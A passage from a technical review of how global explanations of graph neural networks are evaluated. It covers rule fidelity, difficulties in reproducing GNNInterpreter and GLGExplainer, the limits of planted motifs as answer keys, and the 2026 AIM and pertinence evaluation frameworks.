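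These scores depend heavily on the size of the graph used as the rule. Suppose a GNN calls a molecule mutagenic if it has at least two nitro groups. Of 100 molecules, 50 have two groups, 25 have one and 25 have none. If the explanation is a chain with ten nitro groups, no molecule contains it, so the rule rejects all 100 and has a fidelity of 50%. If the explanation is a single nitro group, the rule disagrees with the GNN only on the 25 molecules with one group, so its fidelity is 75%. A chemist would learn much the same thing from either explanation, that nitro groups raise the GNN's mutagenicity score.

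The conversion is therefore an unfair test of GNNInterpreter. Wang and Shen designed their method to show what kind of graph a model scores highly, and they never claimed that the graph would occur inside real inputs. Armgaan and colleagues attribute GNNInterpreter's failures with continuous features to its reliance on exact subgraph matching, but their own conversion introduced that matching. The scores do support the narrower conclusion that people can't predict a GNN's decisions on new nodes by checking for GNNInterpreter's graphs.

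Geng and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing LogicXGNN only with other methods that produce rules. They left out GNNInterpreter because its scope is different. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it doesn't help a reader choose between rules and graphs as explanations.

Researchers can test an explanation without converting it by showing it to people and asking them to predict the model's output on new inputs, as Lv and Chen did with 40 students. This test could apply to graphs, formulas and sentences, as well as to the interpretive graphs from GDM. The main difficulty is that people may answer from what they already know. A chemist who expects nitro groups to be mutagenic will predict a good model's output well with any explanation, or with none. The test is more informative when the model has a fault that nobody would guess, as with the GNN that accepted eight false motifs as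 House-X.

### Re-running earlier methods

Ranking methods also requires working versions of the older ones, which several groups have had trouble getting. Yue and colleagues could not reproduce all of GNNInterpreter's published results, which they attribute to the loss of the original datasets and a lack of guidance on settings. They tried 1,000 combinations of settings, allowed GNNInterpreter up to twice the training time of their own method, GIN-Graph, and picked the best graphs by eye. GNNInterpreter still produced no valid graph for three of the four motif classes or for two of the three classes in the dataset of coloured cycles. On the house class, its ten best graphs averaged 0.119 on Yue and colleagues' validation score, compared with 0.970 for GIN-Graph.

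This was a generous attempt, but the comparison has two weaknesses. For the motif classes, GIN-Graph learned from graphs that Yue and colleagues had already pruned. When it learned from the original graphs, it also failed to produce the bare motifs and generated a dense cluster attached to a sparse graph. Yue and colleagues also judged validity inconsistently. They call GIN-Graph's graphs for the two difficult cycle classes acceptable, although their own score for these graphs was close to 0.

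The comparison between GDM and GNNInterpreter has a similar problem. GNNInterpreter's official code was not available when Nian and colleagues submitted their paper, so they wrote their own version from the published description. On MUTAG, the target model assigned only 70% of this version's graphs to the intended class, whereas Wang and Shen had reported an average class probability of 1.000. The two groups explained different GNNs, so some difference is expected. But GNNInterpreter optimises for a high class score, so a version that often misses the intended class may not be a fair test of the method. XGNN's result on the same measure fell from 100% in the 2023 version of the GDM paper to 71% in the published one, and GDM's fell from 96.7% to 82.7%.

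GLGExplainer has had two re-runs, one by GraphTrail's authors and one by Geng and colleagues. The table gives fidelity in concept space, in percent.

| Method | Dataset | Original paper | GraphTrail's authors | LogicXGNN's authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLGExplainer | BAMultiShapes | 96 | 48 | 57.5 |
| GLGExplainer | Mutagenicity | 81 | 62 | 62.2 |
| GLGExplainer | NCI1 | – | 57 | 58.1 |
| GraphTrail | BAMultiShapes | 87 | – | 84.7 |
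| GraphTrail | Mutagenicity | 72 | – | 73.9 |
| GraphTrail | NCI1 | 72 | – | 68.7 |

Geng and colleagues write that their results are largely consistent with the original papers. This is true for GraphTrail, but their GLGExplainer results are far below those originally reported and agree with the other re-run.

Missing code may be part of the reason. GLGExplainer's public repository contains ready-made local explanations but not the program that generates them, so Geng and colleagues had to add PGExplainer and tune it themselves. For a step that requires knowledge of the subject, they used concepts from their own method, LogicXGNN. They report that the GLGExplainer team advised them and said it had also struggled to get consistent results because of "high stochasticity" in training. The published 96% may therefore have come from an unusually good run, or the re-runs may have used worse local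 explanations, and the figures alone are not enough to tell which.

GraphTrail's fidelity held up, but its subgraphs changed from run to run. Geng and colleagues report that GraphTrail's developers confirmed the variation but replied that fidelity stays stable. The developers also said they had redrawn some subgraphs by hand for their paper to avoid chemically impossible ones, so the published pictures look better than what a user would get. Geng and colleagues overstate the criticism in their introduction, where they say that none of GraphTrail's subgraphs for Mutagenicity was chemically valid, while their own table gives 62%.

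For consistency of the Mutagenicity subgraphs across runs, LogicXGNN scored 66.7%, GLGExplainer 40.0% and GraphTrail 37.5%. But each run also trained a new GNN, and explanations of different GNNs ought to differ. LogicXGNN is deterministic, so all of its variation must come from the GNNs. Some of the variation in the other two methods presumably does too. Explaining a single GNN several times would show how much variation comes from the methods themselves.

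Everyone who re-ran these methods was promoting a competing method, and small choices can favour the new one. For instance, Geng and colleagues reported LogicXGNN's best result over several tree depths but ran the two older methods with their default settings. None of these re-runs covers GDM.

### A planted motif is a weak answer key

Researchers could avoid many of these difficulties if they knew the right explanation of a model in advance. Synthetic datasets come with the right explanation of the data, because their creators planted the motif that determines each label, but a model trained on them may have learned something else.

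This can easily happen on BA-Motif. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge, so a GNN might separate the classes by responding only to the two nodes that this edge joins. A perfect explanation of that GNN would mark only those two nodes. Evaluators often measure overlap by dividing the number of nodes in both the explanation and the motif by the number in either. The perfect explanation would score 2/5, or 0.4, while a wrong one that marked the whole house would score 1.

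In *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, Proszewska and Siddharth (2026) trained a graph isomorphism network that classified 99.6% of the BA-Motif graphs correctly. The best of three explainers had an overlap of only 0.50 with the motifs, even though Proszewska and Siddharth chose the cut-off for important nodes to maximise it. The explainer may have missed half of what the network used, or the network may have used only part of the motif.

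Scoring explanations against the answer key can also penalise a method for describing the GNN correctly. Yue and colleagues infer that the planted motifs, though decisive for their GNN, are not the subgraphs with the highest class probability. Even their most aggressive pruning left some extra nodes attached. A method that correctly found the graph with the highest class probability would therefore get a lower score for not returning the motif alone. GnnXemplar's rule for inactive users would also get a lower score, because it describes the GNN's mistake rather than the true pattern.

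Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, point out that the correct explanation of the MUTAG data is uncertain, because its labels come from experiments and may depend on subtler factors than the nitro group. They offer an alternative dataset of 50,000 real molecules with labels computed from explicit rules. The tasks include predicting whether a molecule contains boron and whether it has a ring of more than six atoms.

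They also checked whether GNNs had learned the rules, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. With each class weighted by its size, a graph isomorphism network scored above 99.9% on the boron, phosphorus and halogen tasks. On the large-ring task, it scored 93.0% with that weighting but only 70.0% when both classes counted equally. The rule is a reasonable standard for judging explanations on the first three tasks, where a GNN has few other ways to be almost always right, but a poor one for large rings, where the network evidently follows some other rule.

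The benchmark marks the relevant atoms and bonds in each molecule, so it suits tests of local explanations, but its halogen task would also be a good test of global ones. A molecule is positive if it contains fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine, and a complete explanation must include all four. A single high-scoring graph might show only one of them, and a set of interpretive graphs might omit the rarest.

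### Two evaluation frameworks from 2026

Proszewska and Siddharth's framework, AIM, has ten measures, four of which concern the whole model. The one closest to a ranking of global explanations is model-level accuracy. It compares the explanation graphs $H_1, \ldots, H_m$ with the known correct patterns $E_1, \ldots, E_k$:

$$\text{A2} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\,\min_{i}\,\text{GED}(H_i, E_j)$$

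GED is the graph edit distance, the kind GCFExplainer uses, scaled to between 0 and 1. The formula averages the distance from each correct pattern to its closest explanation graph.

The measure is lenient in three ways. Only the closest graph counts, so a model with one house, one five-node cycle and eight meaningless graphs gets a perfect score. The formula also ignores classes, so showing the house for the cycle class is not penalized. Finally, the two motifs in BA-Motif are only one edit apart. With GCFExplainer's scaling, the distance between them is 1/21, so a model that shows only houses scores 0.98.

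Proszewska and Siddharth applied the measure to ProtGNN and two graph kernel networks, which classify an input by comparing it with small graphs learned during training. The scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.83 on three datasets, so the learned graphs were some distance from the expected patterns. Ordinary GNNs have no built-in graphs, so they received no score. But the formula needs only graphs, so it would work equally well on those generated by XGNN, GNNInterpreter or GDM.

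Two other AIM measures test whether a model uses the learned graphs built into it. They randomly change the graphs' nodes or edges and record how much the explanations of single predictions change. The explanations changed little, which suggests that the models rely on their learned graphs less than their design implies. These measures don't require known correct explanations, but they work only for self-explaining models.

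Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, drop the answer key altogether. They argue that an explanation should reflect the model's behaviour even where it departs from the pattern that people expect. Their measure of faithfulness, pertinence, removes edges or replaces features in the order of their importance until the prediction flips. It then compares the model's output after each change with the output under a random order:

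$$p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\left[C_{\text{expl}}(k) < C_{\text{rand}}(k)\right]$$

*K* is the number of changes needed, and *C*(*k*) is the output after *k* of them. Suppose the model's probability after each change is 0.8, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.4 in the explainer's order, and 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.65 in a random order. The probability is lower in the explainer's order at three of the four steps, so *p* is 0.75. The final score averages *p* over many random orders. Ties count against the explainer, so an order no better than chance can score below 0.5.

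The other measures are the number of changes needed to flip the prediction, the similarity of repeated explanations of the same input, and running time. In node classification, Integrated Gradients had a pertinence of 0.87 for edges. GNNExplainer had only 0.54 for edges, barely better than chance, but 0.90 for node features. These results matter indirectly for global methods that start from local explanations, such as GLGExplainer.

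Nerini and colleagues tested eight local explainers on node and edge tasks. They did not test global methods or graph classification. Neither framework includes retraining, so neither can check the claim that GDM recovers the training procedure. Nerini and colleagues' software is also proprietary, which will make their results harder to reproduce.

### What each measure can miss

The table sets out the main measures by the kind of explanation they suit. "Retraining" stands for the view behind GDM.

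| Measure | What it takes as input | View it serves | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability or predictive accuracy | Explanation graphs and the finished model | High-scoring graphs | The graphs resemble no real input |
| GIN-Graph's validation score | The same, plus real graphs of the class | High-scoring graphs | The pattern is in the data but the model ignores it |
| Rule fidelity | A formula over concepts, the finished model and test inputs | Rules | The subgraphs shown to the reader don't match the concepts |
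| Data-grounded fidelity | The formula with its subgraphs, the finished model and test inputs | Rules | The rule names a pattern that merely accompanies the one the model uses |
| GraphOracle's masking test | A self-explaining model, its ranked subgraphs and test inputs | Joint training | The model already in use works differently |
| AIM's check on built-in graphs | A self-explaining model and an explainer of single predictions | Joint training | The local explanations change but the predictions don't |
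| AIM's model-level accuracy | Explanation graphs and known correct patterns | Any view that returns graphs | The model learned something other than the known patterns |
| Model utility | Labelled explanation graphs and labelled test graphs | Retraining | The surrogate makes different mistakes from the target |
| Model fidelity | Labelled explanation graphs, the target model and test graphs | Retraining | The models agree only because both learned the task |
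| Pertinence | One input, its ranked edges or features, and the finished model | None (local explanations) | The explanation doesn't hold for the rest of the class |
| Prediction by people | An explanation in any form and the model's output on new inputs | All four | People answer from prior knowledge |
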